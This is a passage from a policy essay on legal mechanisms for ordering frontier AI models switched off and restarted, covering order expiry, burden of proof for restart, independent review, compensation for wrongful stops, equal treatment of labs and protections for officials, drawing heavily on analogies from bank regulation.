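The rules on leniency are easier to adapt to AI models. After a trigger, they could require a holder to stop the model within a day or give written reasons for leaving it on. Leaving it on would also require a second holder's permission, which would expire after a week or two because ninety days is too long for a model that could cause harm within hours.

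### Expiry and restart

Orders that lapse unless someone renews them, like those in the FRONTIER Act, limit abuse and make it easier to act on incomplete evidence. But a lab could dispute every request for information until the order lapsed, and a timid holder could let a dangerous model return without openly deciding that it was safe.

The drafters can reduce both problems by changing which decisions expire. An emergency order from one holder might lapse after 14 days. Once two holders had confirmed a danger, the model would stay off until someone gave permission to restart it. That permission would also expire, as it does for a failing bank. An inattentive official could then keep a safe model off, however, so the company would need a right to a decision on restarting it by a fixed date.

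There is a case for requiring stronger evidence to restart a model than to stop it, even though the acceptable risk is the same for both. If the right threshold is a 1% chance of disaster, a model with a 0.8% chance should run whether it is currently on or off. But a holder may have to order a stop on suspicion, whereas by the time of a restart the company has had time to run tests and can reasonably bear the burden of proof. Requiring stronger evidence also protects hospitals and other users from a series of brief restarts and new stops.

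The test could become impossible to pass, because no company can prove that a model will never cause harm, and a holder who fears blame can always ask for another test. The order should therefore name the fault and the evidence that would show the company had fixed it. A partial return can also help, because it exposes fewer people to any remaining fault and provides evidence about the repair. Mythos 5, for example, went back to approved users before the government lifted its controls.

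### Review and compensation

Independent technical reviewers would be most useful after the initial stop, before a holder decides whether to keep the model off. They could test whether the danger was real without having their own revenue or policy at stake. The licensed assessors under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* would mainly review how the largest developers manage risk. A holder deciding whether to keep a particular model off also needs people who can run it and try to reproduce the fault.

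Reviewers can be wrong, and they may become reluctant to criticise a lab they hope to work with again. Waiting for their approval could also delay an urgent stop, so the initial order should not require it. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the national bank regulator records disagreements between its examiners and their supervisors. AI reviewers could record their disagreements too, so that a holder of the power could not present a disputed finding as settled.

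Compensating labs for wrongful stops would discourage careless or vindictive orders and spare labs the full cost of someone else's mistake. But unlike the payments in the worked example, it would not make labs search harder for real dangers, because a lab that found one would still lose its revenue.

Wrongful stops are also hard to identify. In the earlier example of a $1 trillion disaster, a holder who always acted at the right threshold of 1% would stop 99 harmless models for each disaster it prevented. At $3.3 billion each, compensating the labs for all 99 would cost about $327 billion. That is less than the disaster would cost, but few agencies would keep issuing orders if they had to pay the compensation from their own budgets.

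The government could instead compensate the lab only when the holder had no reasonable basis for the order, which would cost far less. The lab would then have to prove that the order was unreasonable, and vague legal grounds would make that difficult. Whatever the standard, a central fund should pay, so that a holder doesn't leave a dangerous model running to protect its budget.

### Rival labs and the people who act

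A holder who stops one lab's model should have to test rival models for the same fault. Otherwise customers may move to a model that is just as dangerous, and officials can use the power against companies they dislike. After the June order against Anthropic, Rozenshtein argued that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set meaningful standards and a defined process.

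Banking shows that regulators can apply a common rule unequally. Some officials and an industry group told GAO that large banks short of capital were more likely than small ones to get financial help or extra time. Six large banks accounted for about 60% of what the FDIC estimated earlier closures would have saved. A government that depends on a leading lab could be tempted to give it similar leeway.

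To treat labs equally, the holders should apply the same tests and threshold to each one, rather than stop them all whenever one is stopped. Two models may have the same ability but very different safeguards, and with an automatic stop for every lab, a false alarm about one model would take them all offline. Common tests would protect competition without that risk, but they would not cover labs abroad. According to *The Law of Stop*, more than 1,200 employees of frontier labs called in July for an international capacity to pace automated AI development.

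The people who order a stop also need protection, because they can lose their jobs even when the stop is correct. Fixed terms, public funding for their legal defence and immunity for decisions made in good faith would all help. A mandatory rule can also help. Regulators told GAO that one such rule, prompt corrective action, helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to leave them open. The employees who supply the warning need protection too. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, recommends secure channels through which lab staff could report dangers to the government without retaliation.

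Such protection can also shelter a careless or partisan official, so it should not cover someone who invents evidence or acts for private gain. It also doesn't help with a holder who ignores a warning, a problem banking law handles separately. When a bank failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the regulator's inspector general generally has to investigate how the regulator supervised the bank, report within six months and release the report on request. A similar review after every serious AI incident would make it harder for a holder to assume that doing nothing was safer for their career.
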